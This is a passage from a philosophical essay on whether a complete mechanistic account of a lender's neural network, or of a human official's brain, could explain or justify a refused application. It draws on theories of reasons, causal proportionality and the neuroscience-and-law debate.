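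Giving someone a reason for a decision also means offering it as a justification. If the lender treats 9.1% only as an instrument reading, the main question is whether the instrument works. If it gives Ana that figure as a reason for refusing her, she can also ask why the figure should count against her. This is compatible with Davidson's view, because the same consideration can help cause a decision and later be challenged as a justification.

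### The argument in numbered steps

These distinctions lead to an argument that even complete knowledge of the lender's network would not give Ana what she wants:

1. Ana is asking what justifies the lender's refusal.
2. A complete mechanistic description of the network covers only what happened in it, and what would have happened if the application or the network had been different.
3. No description of that kind entails that refusing her was justified.
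4. Therefore, a complete mechanistic description of the network cannot answer Ana.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. The argument also needs the assumption that any answer to a request for a justification must entail that the decision was justified.

### Whether Ana wants a justification

Ana may not want a justification. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, points out that refused applicants often want to know what to do next. Someone whom an insurer rejects for an existing illness can't change the illness, but can still look for another insurer or vote for changes to the healthcare system. For these purposes, applicants only need to know which facts made the difference, so the argument that no mechanism can justify a decision does not apply.

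Babic and colleagues think people who ask for explanations usually want justifications. They imagine a child who throws a rock at a window. If a parent demanded an explanation and the child began, "I moved my left arm to pick up the rock", the parent would interrupt, wanting to know why the child thought throwing it was acceptable. But another parent might want to know whether the child was aiming at the window or at a wasp. This is a question about the child's motivating reason, and the answer could affect how much the parent blames the child.

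The premise is therefore true of only some of the things Ana could mean by "why me?". The argument still matters for those, especially "why should I bear this?".

### Whether a mechanistic description includes any standards

One could object that engineers describe what happens but also call some parts faulty, which implies a standard those parts fail to meet. If a damaged chip raised Ana's estimate, a complete account of the network would seem to include the judgment that something had gone wrong.

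But the standard comes from the lender's purposes for the network, and meeting it would not justify those purposes. The insurer's network imagined earlier could work without fault and still treat claimants unfairly.

### Adding a norm to a mechanism

The premise about entailment is the strongest of the three. Babic and colleagues state the general principle behind it, that people cannot derive values from facts. Philosophers usually trace the idea to David Hume.

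However, most philosophers think normative reasons are facts. The fact that Ana's credit file goes back only three years may be a normative reason for refusing her a loan, and a mechanistic account could include it. But the account would leave out that this fact counts in favour of refusing her, and that it counts enough to justify the refusal.

Some philosophers believe that even claims of this kind state facts about the natural world. On one such view, you have a reason to go to a party if going would get you something you desire, such as a chance to dance. If that is right, a complete description of the world might entail what the lender has reason to do. But a description of the network leaves out what the lender wants, how borrowers behave and what losing the house would mean to Ana, so these philosophers can accept the premise too.

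The unstated assumption is much weaker, because people rarely justify anything by giving facts that entail it was right. A bank manager who says "your file is very short" relies on the norm, which both parties already accept, that a bank may turn down people who are unlikely to repay. A mechanistic finding can work the same way. Suppose everyone agrees that a lender must not hold a person's foreign birth against them, and an engineer finds a feature that tracks foreign birth and pushed Ana's estimate above 8%. Together, the norm and the finding defeat the lender's justification for refusing her on that estimate.

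In another example, Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent system that allocates donated organs fairly, except that it marks down patients who drive red sports cars. They conclude that understanding a system does not always make people trust it. The example also shows how useful understanding can be, because a patient who knew about the sports-car rule would have a strong objection.

Defeating a justification in this way is easier than establishing one, because a single improper factor may be enough for an objection. To show that the refusal was justified, the lender would have to rule out improper factors, produce evidence about borrowers, and argue that its policy is fair.

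Causal knowledge can also show whether a norm still supports a decision. In another example from Babic and colleagues, doctors in a flu outbreak treat the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The rule may still be a good justification if the white patients really are sicker, but it may fail if the doctors' measure of sickness more often misses illness in Black patients. The refusal rates alone don't show which is true, so someone has to find out what caused the difference.

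These cases support only the weaker conclusion that a mechanistic description cannot justify the refusal by itself. It can still be an essential part of an argument for or against the refusal.

### Whether a mechanism could reveal a reason

If Davidson is right that the reasons people act on are causes, finding the causes of a decision might reveal the reason for it. Suppose a loan officer who refused Ana a loan knew her file was short and also disliked her accent. The officer says only the file mattered. On Davidson's view, this is a claim about what caused the refusal, so evidence about causes could disprove it.

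Davidson himself would not expect the discovery to be straightforward. He denied that strict laws connect mental states with physical ones, so an investigator could not use a formula to turn a physical description into a list of reasons. The investigator would also have to make sense of what the officer believed and wanted. If Anscombe is right, searching for causes is the wrong way to look for the officer's reason.

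Whether a model could have reasons is an open question. Even if the lender's network had them and researchers could read them off its circuits, they would be motivating reasons, and knowing them might not show that the decision was justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. Someone who could read his mind perfectly would learn his motivating reason, but Desdemona is faithful, and infidelity would not justify killing her anyway.

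The dispute between Anscombe and Davidson affects whether mechanistic knowledge could reveal what moved a decider, but on either view that knowledge is not enough to justify the decision.

### Taylor's case against a right to explanation

Taylor begins with why people want explanations of automated decisions. Explanations make decisions more transparent, which helps people check whether the decisions are fair, protect their own autonomy and judge whether a system harms society. Not every explanation has to serve all these purposes, but people should generally have access to explanations that do.

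She makes two assumptions about explanation that she considers fairly uncontroversial. The first is that a successful explanation suits its context, as van Fraassen's story of the tower illustrates. The second is that we can at least partly explain an event by citing a *difference-maker*, a factor without which it would not have happened. For example, a thrown rock helps explain a broken window if the window would not have broken without it.

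Taylor argues that knowing which factor made the difference is sometimes not enough. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. Loan history might matter because it indicates how responsibly someone borrows, or because it correlates with wealth. Using it as a sign of wealth would arguably be less fair and could entrench inequality.

Her other example is a viewer to whom YouTube recommends a conspiracy video because it resembles videos the viewer has already watched. That sounds harmless, but it sounds more exploitative if similarity matters because people who watch conspiracy videos are especially likely to keep watching for hours. Taylor thinks that in both cases people want a *reason explanation*, which gives the motivation and justification for letting that factor make a difference.

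She then raises three problems for the idea that people have a *right* to such explanations. First, complex systems may not reliably yield difference-makers, and an explanation that exists only in principle would not help, because actual people need to be able to use it. Second, asking an automated system for its reasons may not make sense. She compares it to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on her car. Third, institutions would have to reveal far more about their decisions than anyone has ever required of actuaries or bank managers. Defenders of the right would need a very strong case to justify that burden, although it does not refute the right.

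Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich or promotes racist policies, people can object to it without finding out why. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny as something women face, whatever the men responsible think or feel. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect fairness and autonomy.

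Mechanistic transparency would solve much of her first problem, but it would not give Ana the knowledge, so Taylor's point about actual people still applies.

Her examples also combine two questions. The first is whether a long loan history is a sign of responsibility or merely of wealth. This is partly a question about borrowers, and researchers could investigate it without attributing reasons to anyone. The second is why the lender considers it acceptable to use loan history, and only this question has to be answered with somebody's reason.

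Judging by outcomes would help Ana if, for example, auditors found that newcomers with short files repaid as often as everyone else. But neither an audit of thousands of loans nor the published goals that Loi and colleagues recommend would show her what had counted against her.

### Explainable and justifiable algorithms

Babic and colleagues go further than Taylor and argue that people should ask for justifications instead of explanations. On their account, an *explainable* algorithm would come with motivating reasons for its decisions, and a *justifiable* one with normative reasons. They regard methods such as LIME as rationalisation and think they do not reliably provide either kind of reason.

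In their view, an algorithm is justifiable if the benefits and harms people can expect from its use have a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification. If it is also reliable, people can trust it without understanding it. People already trust paracetamol, although scientists do not fully understand how it relieves pain.

Babic and colleagues illustrate this with a queue of 100 people who need kidneys. An algorithm puts 50 white patients first, all in their fifties and in poor health, and 50 Black patients after them, all in their twenties and in good health. Tom, a Black patient, is in 57th place. To justify his place, someone would have to discuss how much each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and whether race played any part. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how his place could be justifiable, though they consider whether it might be if a coin toss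 had produced the queue.

They also compare justification with an appeal in court. An appeal judge examines the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and does not investigate what really moved that judge. A judge may have wanted to protect wetlands all along and still give a persuasive argument that a law about "navigable waters" covers them.

The comparison is helpful, but Babic and colleagues admit an important exception. Evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe would matter on appeal, however good the written opinion was. Mechanistic research could uncover something similar in the lender's network. The lender might tell Ana, correctly, that a short credit file is a good reason for caution, when the network had raised her estimate because she was born abroad. The lender could give every applicant a respectable justification while holding some to a stricter standard.

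Babic and colleagues acknowledge that organisations can use justifications to placate people, and they say that misleading ones are worse as justifications. But somebody would need evidence of what the network did to discover that the lender's justification was misleading, and this might come from comparing many decisions or from studying the circuits. Their claim that mechanistic explanations are neither necessary nor desirable therefore seems too strong. They are right that Ana may need a justification more than an explanation, but she also needs some assurance that the justification matches how the lender treated her.

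### Reasons held by proxy

Taylor allows that an automated system might have reasons *by proxy*, because its decisions may reflect the reasons of the organisation that uses it. Ana's lender had reasons for predicting default and for setting the cutoff at 8%, and she could ask whether they were good. Taylor replies that organisations often keep their reasons hidden too. But this is a practical obstacle, which the lender could remove by telling Ana its reasons.

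The lender's reasons do not explain everything that happened to her. Nobody there decided how heavily a short credit file should count against people who want large loans, so the lender may have no reason for that weighting.

Anscombe held that her question "Why?" does not apply when a person can truthfully answer, "I did not know I was doing that." In Singh's example, a man sprays his lawn with grass killer, thinking it is weed killer. He can say why he is spraying the lawn, but if someone asks why he is spraying it with grass killer, he can only be surprised. The lender can likewise say why it refuses people whose estimates exceed 8%. But if it does not know what its network has learned, it cannot say why it holds short files against people who want large loans.

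Once engineers had reported finding this pattern in the network's mechanism, the lender could no longer say it did not know. If it kept using the network, Ana could ask why it still counted short files this way. The lender might reply that such borrowers default more often, or admit that it had no particular reason, which Anscombe regards as a possible answer to her question "Why?" The engineers' report would identify the practice the lender had to justify, but would not justify it.

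## Explanatory relevance and the right amount of detail

Engineers who had traced Ana's 9.1% through the network could report their findings in one sentence or in several million numbers, and both reports could be true. Philosophers disagree about whether the short report would explain her refusal better or just be easier to read.

### The square peg and the red target

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam used the example of a peg and a wooden board with two holes to argue that extra detail can spoil an explanation. One hole is round and an inch across, and the other is square with one-inch sides. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) describes the peg as a cube with sides of 15/16 of an inch. The peg fits through the square hole but not the round one, because each face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner.

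A physicist could in principle deduce the same result from a description of every particle in the peg and the board, but Putnam denied that this deduction would explain it. Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism* reports that Putnam thought an explanation had to bring out the relevant features of a situation instead of burying them in irrelevant information. Any rigid peg and board with these measurements would behave the same way, whatever their material.

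In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at red targets only. Someone shows her a scarlet target, and she pecks. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, compares three explanations of why she pecked. "Because it was scarlet" may lead people to conclude that a crimson target would not have worked, and "because it was coloured" may lead them to conclude that a blue one would have. "Because it was red" leads to neither mistake.

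*Proportionality* is the requirement that a cited cause contain enough detail to account for the effect and no more.

### Tests for the right amount of detail

Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, holds that a cause should be *required* for its effect, so that nothing less would have done, and *enough* for it, so that nothing more was needed. He makes this precise with the idea of *screening off*. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the one occurred without the other. A proportional cause meets two conditions:

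- It screens off every more detailed version of itself. Sophie would still have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet, so red screens off scarlet.
- No less detailed version screens it off. Sophie would not have pecked at a target that was coloured but not red, so coloured does not screen off red.

James Woodward's version belongs to *interventionism*. On this view, tickling causes laughter, for example, if an experimenter could change whether people laugh by tickling them or not. Woodward treats causes and effects as variables with at least two possible values, such as "peck" and "not peck". His condition, which Franklin-Hall (2014) quotes in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, is that a proportional causal claim gives accurate information about when each value of the effect would occur, and only that information. To test a claim, one varies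 the cause and checks whether the effect changes as the claim implies.

In *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward describes two ways a claim can fall short of proportionality. It suffers from *falsity* if it implies a dependence that does not exist, as "because it was coloured" implies that Sophie would peck at blue. It suffers from *omission* if it leaves out a dependence that does exist, as "because it was scarlet" leaves out that she would peck at other reds. Woodward thinks omission comes in degrees, so a claim can be less proportional than another and still be true.

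Michael Strevens proposes starting with a detailed description of causes that were sufficient for the event, then removing a detail or replacing it with something more general. If the remaining causes are still sufficient, the detail made no difference and stays out; otherwise it goes back in. The procedure ends when no more detail can be removed. The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* summarises the result as the most general cause that is still sufficient for the effect. For the peg, the procedure would remove the colour and the positions of the particles but keep the rigidity, the shapes and the measurements.

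Around 1990, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed an account of *program explanation* that answers the kind of objection that says the squareness can't explain anything because the particles did all the pushing. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. One molecule broke the first bond in the glass. The water's temperature didn't strike the glass, but because of it, some molecule was almost certain to hit hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack, because it ensures that some lower-level cause will produce it. Someone who knows only about the molecule doesn't know that the flask would have cracked without that molecule.

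### Four explanations of Ana's refusal

Under the simple rule fitted to Ana's case earlier, she would have needed about five years of credit history, instead of three, to bring her estimate below 8% with a loan-to-value ratio of 92%. The table tests four explanations of her refusal by changing details of her application. It assumes that her three-year file was exactly 1,108 days old.

| Explanation | Change to the application | Result | Detail |
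|---|---|---|---|
| The full list of weights and activations | Ana earns 100 a year less | Refused, though many activations differ | Too much |
| "Your credit file was 1,108 days long" | 200 more days of credit history | Refused, at about 8.8% | Too much |
| "Your file was shorter than about five years at that loan-to-value ratio" | A four-year file, then a six-year file | Refused at about 8.5%, then approved at 7.4% | About right |
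| "We judged you a high risk" | A six-year file | Approved, which Ana could not have predicted | Too little |

Almost every activation in the full list could have been slightly different and Ana would still have been refused, so Strevens's procedure would remove nearly all of them. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, her short file and large loan ensured that some set of activations would push the estimate above 8%, and the list records which set did.

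Ana's exact file length is like the scarlet of Sophie's target, because any length up to about 1,800 days would have led to the same refusal. If the lender cited only the 1,108 days, Ana might apply again a month later, when her file would still be too short.

The five-year explanation needs its final words about the ratio. The lender would have approved her with a three-year file if her ratio had been 88%, so "your file was shorter than about five years" would wrongly imply a general rule. McDonnell imagines a laboratory that has only scarlet and transparent targets. There, "scarlet" and "coloured" no longer mislead anyone, because Sophie could not be shown a crimson or blue target. Similarly, if the lender offered only loans at 92%, the words about the ratio would add nothing.

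"We judged you a high risk" applies to everyone the lender refuses. It omits the relevant detail that the decision depended on the length of Ana's file and the size of her loan.

The five-year figure also depends on the lender's cutoff, which is outside the network. Each extra day of credit history changes the estimate slightly, but the lender refuses every applicant whose estimate is above 8%. If the cutoff had been 7%, the figure from the same network would have been about seven years. And if Ana had asked why her estimate was 9.1% instead of 9.0%, the five-year explanation would have been too vague.

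An explanation can have a suitable amount of detail and still mislead. In another of McDonnell's examples, a lender tells an applicant that his employment contract is too short. That is true, but the system learned from biased records and would have rejected him for his ethnicity anyway, so a longer contract would not have helped. Someone with complete knowledge of the network could discover this second obstacle. Ana faced no such obstacle, since a six-year file would have got her approved.

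### Whether the result depends on the choice of variables

Franklin-Hall argues that Woodward's condition does not favour "red" over "scarlet". Suppose the cause variable has two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value of the cause goes with one value of the effect, as the condition requires. "Scarlet rather than cyan" therefore satisfies the condition as well as "red rather than not red" does.

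She gives a similar example with a threshold. A pigeon pecks when someone puts a weight of 20 grams or more on its back, and today the weight is 30 grams. Both "30 grams rather than 10" and "at least 20 grams rather than less" pass the test. In Ana's case, so do both "1,108 days rather than six years" and "less than about five years rather than more".

An obvious repair is to require the variable to cover every possible value, which Franklin-Hall calls *exhaustivity*. A variable that covers all colours then ranks above one with only scarlet and cyan. But Sophie might also peck if somebody fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum, so "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" covers even more possibilities than "a red target". The repaired test therefore selects a list of everything that could have made her peck, which hardly explains why she pecked this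 time. Ana's equivalent would be "your file was too short for your loan, or you were bankrupt, or something else was wrong", which is little better than "we judged you a high risk".

One reply limits what such a list may combine. Sober notes that even the law that water boils above 100°C covers a long list of temperatures, such as 101°C and 102°C. He accepts that they all produce boiling by the same type of process, but doubts that this settles what can count as a law. Strevens stops his procedure with a similar requirement, that the cases a description covers be causally alike. File lengths under five years plausibly meet this requirement, but a short file and a bankruptcy may not.

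Woodward replies that things which can vary independently should be separate variables. An experimenter can tickle Sophie without showing her a red target, and a single variable that combines the two hides the effect of each. Ana can likewise borrow less without having a longer credit file. This seems the most useful reply for her, because it explains why the lender should mention the file and the loan separately.

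Others look for a balance. In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) defends interventionism by arguing that moderately abstract explanations balance specificity with generality. Franklin-Hall proposes in *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation* that the best explanation cites the causes that make the event most stable, with the least detail. Ana's refusal is stable in this sense because she would still have been refused under many small changes to her application. The five-year explanation accounts for that in a few words.

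All these replies need a source of sensible variables, and Franklin-Hall thinks every theory of causal explanation has this problem. For Ana, the lender's application form supplies "length of credit file", but nothing guarantees that the network divides applications in the same way. Yablo borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine about a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. Many different brain states would count as wanting to get onto that roof, and Quine thought no manageable anatomical description could cover them all. Their relation to the roof unites them. The activations that lead to refusal might also have little in common that an engineer could describe in terms of units and weights, even if they all come from applicants with files under five years.

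### Whether extra detail makes an explanation worse

Sober thinks Putnam confused explaining too much with not explaining at all. It would be a mistake to say that the peg went through the square hole because it was green, since its colour had no causal role. The particles did have a causal role, so describing them explains the result to anyone who wants that much detail. Lugg similarly suggests that a deduction from the particles might still be an explanation, though not a *revealing* one.

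Detail that is useless to one person can be essential to another. In Sober's example, cigarette smoke contains one of two ingredients that cause lung cancer. Each might tend to produce a different kind of tumour, which might respond to different treatments. "He smoked" may be all the patient's family wants to know, but a cancer researcher needs to know which ingredient was responsible. An auditor might need the figure of 1,108 days to discover that the lender had counted from the wrong date, or the full list of activations to find a hardware fault.

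Franklin-Hall adds that a description of a mechanism's workings always answers more questions about what would have happened than one that treats the mechanism as a black box. An auditor could use the full list of weights, but not the five-year explanation, to calculate Ana's estimate with one unit switched off. Franklin-Hall also notes that Woodward's condition applies straightforwardly only to finer and coarser descriptions of the same cause, such as scarlet and red. The condition can therefore rank "1,108 days" below "less than about five years", but it does not show that the full list is a bad explanation in general.

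*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* distinguishes three views of what is wrong with a causal claim that cites a disproportionate cause: the claim is false, it explains less, or it is only unhelpful in conversation. The first view is hard to accept. Woodward describes an objection by Lawrence Shapiro and Sober, in which a quantity Y equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. If X is 3, it would be odd to deny that this caused Y to be 6, even though 22 would have given the same result. It would be equally odd to deny that Ana's file of 1,108 days helped to cause her refusal.

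Sober concludes that choosing between more and less detail is a matter of taste, but this goes too far once someone has asked a definite question. Whether one more day of credit history would have changed the lender's decision is a matter of fact, and Ana needs an explanation that reflects that fact. The auditor is asking a different question and can reasonably want the exact number of days.

### When no short description is accurate

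The five-year explanation works because the network's estimate falls steadily as the file gets longer. Suppose another lender's network refuses Ana with a three-year file, would approve her with three years and two months, and would refuse her again with four years. Suppose also that these cutoffs depend on dozens of other items on the form. An accurate description of the pattern might then be almost as long as the list of weights.

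Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, since people understand data by finding regularities that let them describe it more briefly. Under what they call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, they conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that let networks handle new cases successfully, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed otherwise. But they accept that networks also memorise some answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, which the conjecture does not cover. If Ana's refusal came from memorisation or faulty rules, there might be no general pattern to report.

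The lender would then have to choose between three unsatisfactory explanations. It could give a short rule and admit how often the rule is wrong. It could tell Ana truthfully that a file of three years and two months would have got her approved, but that explanation has the same weakness as "scarlet rather than cyan". She might wait six months and be refused again. Or it could send her the full list, which is accurate but useless to her.

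Woodward holds that proportionality comes in degrees, so the lender could still look for the least bad explanation. But better research would not remove the difficulty, which lies in how the network makes its estimates. Sober reports that Putnam agreed with Alan Garfinkel that a good explanation should still hold when its assumptions change slightly. No short explanation of Ana's refusal could meet this standard if a few weeks of credit history could reverse the decision and a few more could restore it.

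Mechanistic transparency would be useful here in a different way, because it could show that no better short explanation exists. Ana could then object to the lender's use of such an erratic network, and the lender might replace it with a more regular one.

### Finding the right explanation in complete knowledge

Someone who understood the original lender's network completely could calculate Ana's estimate for any file length and any loan. Given the cutoff, they could derive the five-year explanation. But they could also derive countless other true statements, including how much each unit contributed and what the estimate would have been with 1,109 days of credit history.

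Woodward distinguishes an explanation that shows how one thing depends on another from a body of knowledge that only implies such an explanation. The record of Ana's run and the network's weights imply the five-year explanation, but they don't distinguish it from everything else they imply. To select it, someone would have to know three facts that are not in the network: that the lender refuses estimates above 8%, that Ana is asking about the refusal and not the exact estimate, and that she would rather hear about years of credit history than activations.

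With those facts, the selection is fairly easy in Ana's case. Even the clerk who resubmits applications could find the five-year figure. Complete knowledge would help more if the pattern were irregular, or if the lender wanted to be sure that nothing else would stop her after five years.

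## A complete neuroscience of a human official's decision

Human decisions have mechanisms too, but people rarely accept a description of the mechanism as an explanation. Suppose a benefits officer refuses a man's claim for help with his rent. His form is stamped as received on 3 June, three days after the deadline. When he asks why she refused him, she hands him a complete and correct account of her brain activity from when she opened his file to when she pressed the "refuse" button. It lists when every neuron fired and how this activity made her finger move.

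The neuroscientific account is entirely true and is about his case, but he would have learned more if the official had said, "Your form was late." The account may be too long to read, or it may leave out her reason. Or he may have wanted her to answer for what she did, which no document could do for her. These possibilities have different consequences for Ana's lender.

### Bones and sinews

Socrates makes a similar complaint in Plato's *Phaedo* (Fowler's 1914 translation), set in prison on the day of his execution. He tells his friends that he once heard someone reading from a book by Anaxagoras, who held that mind arranges everything. Socrates expected Anaxagoras to explain why it was best for things to be as they are. If the earth was at the centre, for example, Anaxagoras would explain why that was the best place for it. Instead, Socrates found that Anaxagoras explained things by citing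 air, ether and water.

Socrates compares Anaxagoras to someone who claims that Socrates does everything with intelligence, but then explains why he is sitting in prison by describing his anatomy. His bones are hard and have joints, and his sinews contract and relax, so he can bend his legs. Socrates says the real causes are that the Athenians thought it best to condemn him and that he thought it right to stay and accept the penalty. If he had thought it better to escape, the same bones and sinews would have been in Megara or Boeotia long ago.

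In the *Phaedo*, Socrates admits that he could not have acted on his decision without a body. But he distinguishes a cause from what it needs in order to be a cause, and he thinks most people confuse the two.

Socrates' remark about Megara is a good argument against incomplete mechanical explanations, but rejecting a complete one requires a further argument. His bones and sinews would have been the same whether he stayed or fled, so they cannot explain why he stayed rather than fled. His brain activity, however, would have been different if he had decided to escape, so the same objection does not apply to a complete account of his brain. It is also unclear whether brain activity is only a condition that lets his decision take effect. If thinking it right to stay was itself something that happened in his brain, a complete account would describe the real cause, though perhaps not in terms he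 would recognise.

### The parity argument

One way to argue against complete mechanistic explanations is to compare the officer's brain with a neural network:

1. If someone asks an official for her reasons, a complete account of her brain is not an acceptable answer.
2. A complete mechanistic account of a network is like the brain account in every respect that makes the brain account unacceptable.
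3. Therefore, a complete mechanistic account of a network is not an acceptable answer to someone who asks for the reasons behind a decision.

By the parity argument, people should demand at least as much from an algorithm as from a person. Zerilli and colleagues also compared algorithms with people, but they concluded that nobody should demand more from an algorithm than from a person.

Whether the argument works depends on what is wrong with the brain account. If the only problem is its length, a summary would solve it for both the officer and the network.

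### What a good enough neuroscience could report

Suppose neuroscientists who fully understood the officer's brain added a summary to their account: "She believed that the form was late and that the rules required her to refuse late claims, and she meant to follow the rules." This summary gives the officer's motivating reason, and the claimant could hardly reject it just because the evidence came from the officer's neurons. An account that included it would therefore be a counterexample to the parity argument's opening premise.

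A defender of the argument might reply that the summary is no longer neuroscience, because it uses everyday terms such as "belief" and "intention". But then the argument rules out only uninterpreted accounts. Mechanistic transparency includes understanding as well as data, so the argument would not rule out an interpreted account of Ana's network.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a computer chip and found a large difference between data and understanding. Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles, because engineers already understand it completely. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the voltage on every wire while the chip started up *Donkey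 Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated the three games as if they were an animal's behaviours.

Neuroscientists often study what a part of the brain does by seeing what happens when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the same by forcing each transistor in turn to stay on, then checking whether the machine could still draw the first frame of each game. Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were each necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Damage to any of the rest, about 45% of the total, made no difference.

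A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and one game needs some of them at the start while another does not. Someone studying the officer's brain could make the same mistake by labelling a group of neurons "lateness" when the officer used them to read any number.

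Other methods produced misleading patterns. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording present had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction. None of the methods revealed the cycle that engineering students learn, in which a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and sometimes stores the result.

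Jonas and Kording conclude that unlimited data is not enough for understanding, but they do not think understanding is impossible. They accept that brains differ greatly from chips. They also think they would have learned more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip ran, or if they had started with a theory that gave them reason to look for adders.

Seol (2026) argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that researchers who study language models are repeating the mistake on a far larger scale, since the 2020 model GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters. The warning applies to methods that only record correlations and to experiments that switch a part off without establishing what it does. Jonas and Kording mention a demanding test, on which people understand a part of a system if they can describe it well enough to replace it with an artificial one. But the hand-built curve-detecting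 circuit described earlier comes close to passing this test.

Even uninterpreted data could help the claimant. The chip's wiring diagram was enough to simulate it accurately, and a complete record of the officer's brain might make it possible to simulate her too. An investigator could show the simulated officer the same form with an earlier date. If the simulated officer approved it, the claimant would know that lateness had made the difference.

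The investigator would not yet know whether the officer had refused the form because she thought the rules required it or because late forms irritated her. He could tell the simulated officer that the agency had extended the deadline. If the simulation then approved the form, this would be evidence that the real officer had been following the rule. With enough tests like this, he could learn a good deal about what she believed without finding out what any neuron was for.

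However, understanding a chip completely isn't enough to understand the games. The same chip runs all three, and they differ because of the programs held in memory. Anyone who wants to know why Donkey Kong throws barrels has to read the game's program. Similarly, the officer's brain contains her belief about the deadline, but the deadline itself is in the regulations. A complete account of her brain also wouldn't reveal a wrong date stamp, just as the network's circuits wouldn't reveal a credit bureau's mistake in Ana's file.

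### A prejudice the officer does not mention

Suppose the officer usually accepts forms that are a few days late, but she refused this one after reading the claimant's surname. She believes that only the date mattered. "Your form was late" would be true, but it would not explain why she refused him and not the others. A complete account of her brain could reveal the prejudice, so he would have good reason to want it.

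Davies and Alces (2017), in *Neuroscience Changes More Than You Can Think*, argue that some emotional processes never reach awareness, so people cannot reason about them. They also argue that even when people are partly aware of these processes, they may misinterpret the causes of their actions. They think that if either claim is right, the everyday view of human agency rests on false assumptions.

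The legal scholar Stephen Morse had already rejected a similar inference in *Determinism and the Death of Folk Psychology* (2008), where he says that a person can be unaware of what caused her intention and still have formed it and acted on it. Both views could be partly right about the officer. She did intend to refuse a late form, but the surname explains why she did not overlook the lateness as she usually would.

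Current brain scans could not settle the matter. Morse points out that the coloured images in news reports usually show statistical estimates based on changes in blood oxygen, averaged over a group of people. He also cites research in which non-experts were more likely to believe a claim when neuroscience accompanied it, even if the neuroscience was irrelevant. The claimant might therefore find a brain account convincing merely because it contains neuroscience. For now, the officer's decisions about other late forms would be better evidence of prejudice.

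If the brain account revealed a prejudice, the claimant would use it as evidence against the officer's stated reason, just as Ana could use an account of the lender's network. The parity argument is about what people should accept as an answer, so it gives no reason to withhold either account from an investigator.

### Whether neuroscience could replace reasons in law

Some scientists expect neuroscience to change what people ask about one another's actions. Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, agree with Morse that criminal law as written can accommodate anything neuroscience is likely to discover. Under that law, responsibility depends on whether a defendant had a general capacity for rational choice. Showing that events in the brain caused the crime is not a defence, because events in the brain cause everything people do. But Greene and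 Cohen think the law also depends on the public's sense of justice, which neuroscience could change.

Greene and Cohen imagine a man called Mr Puppet, who commits a murder during a drug deal. Scientists chose his genes and scripted every important event in his life so that he would become a criminal. Their method works on 95% of the people they design. Mr Puppet is as rational as other murderers, so the law would hold him responsible. Greene and Cohen think most people would find this unfair because forces beyond his control made him what he is. But genes and environment shape everyone else too, and Greene and Cohen doubt that it matters whether somebody planned the result.

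Greene and Cohen expect neuroscience to make this argument vivid. Every influence on behaviour, from a person's genes to a grandmother's advice, has to act through the brain, which they call a *transparent bottleneck* because scientists may one day be able to observe all of it. They imagine someone watching a film of their own brain choosing between soup and salad. Software marks the neurons that promote choosing soup in red and those that promote choosing salad in blue, and the viewer sees the moment when the blue neurons determine the choice. Greene and Cohen predict that people who grow up with such films will lose interest in who truly deserves punishment. The law would still punish people, but only to prevent harm. They admit that people may never fully give up their sense of free will.

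Morse replies that treating causation as an excuse is a mistake. If it were an excuse, nobody could be responsible for anything in a world where everything has a cause. He would hold Mr Puppet responsible as long as Mr Puppet was rational. He accepts that if knowledge like that in the films became widespread, most people would probably blame the brain instead of the person, but he does not think they would be justified.

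Morse thinks the serious threat would be evidence that people's intentions have no effect on what they do, and that existing experiments do not come close to providing it. In one study, activity in certain brain regions helped predict whether shoppers would buy something, beyond what the shoppers reported about themselves. A newspaper presented this as the brain making the purchase. Morse objects that this account leaves no shopper, "only a brain in a mall", and that people, not brain regions, weigh prices and decide to buy.

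Even if Greene and Cohen are right about punishment, the officer's reasons are no less important. The claimant wants her to correct the decision, whether or not anyone punishes her. He needs to know if she misread the date, misunderstood the rule or disliked his surname, because each calls for a different correction. An agency that had stopped blaming people would still need this information to prevent a repeat.

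Morse's account of law also explains why the officer's reasons matter. He argues that laws affect behaviour mainly because people use them as premises when deciding what to do. If the officer refused the claim because she understood the deadline and applied it, her reason shows how the regulation came to affect the claimant. The film of her neurons would show the same process, but the claimant could not use it to argue that she had misread the regulation unless somebody told him which part of the film showed her interpretation of it.

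### Someone who can answer for the decision

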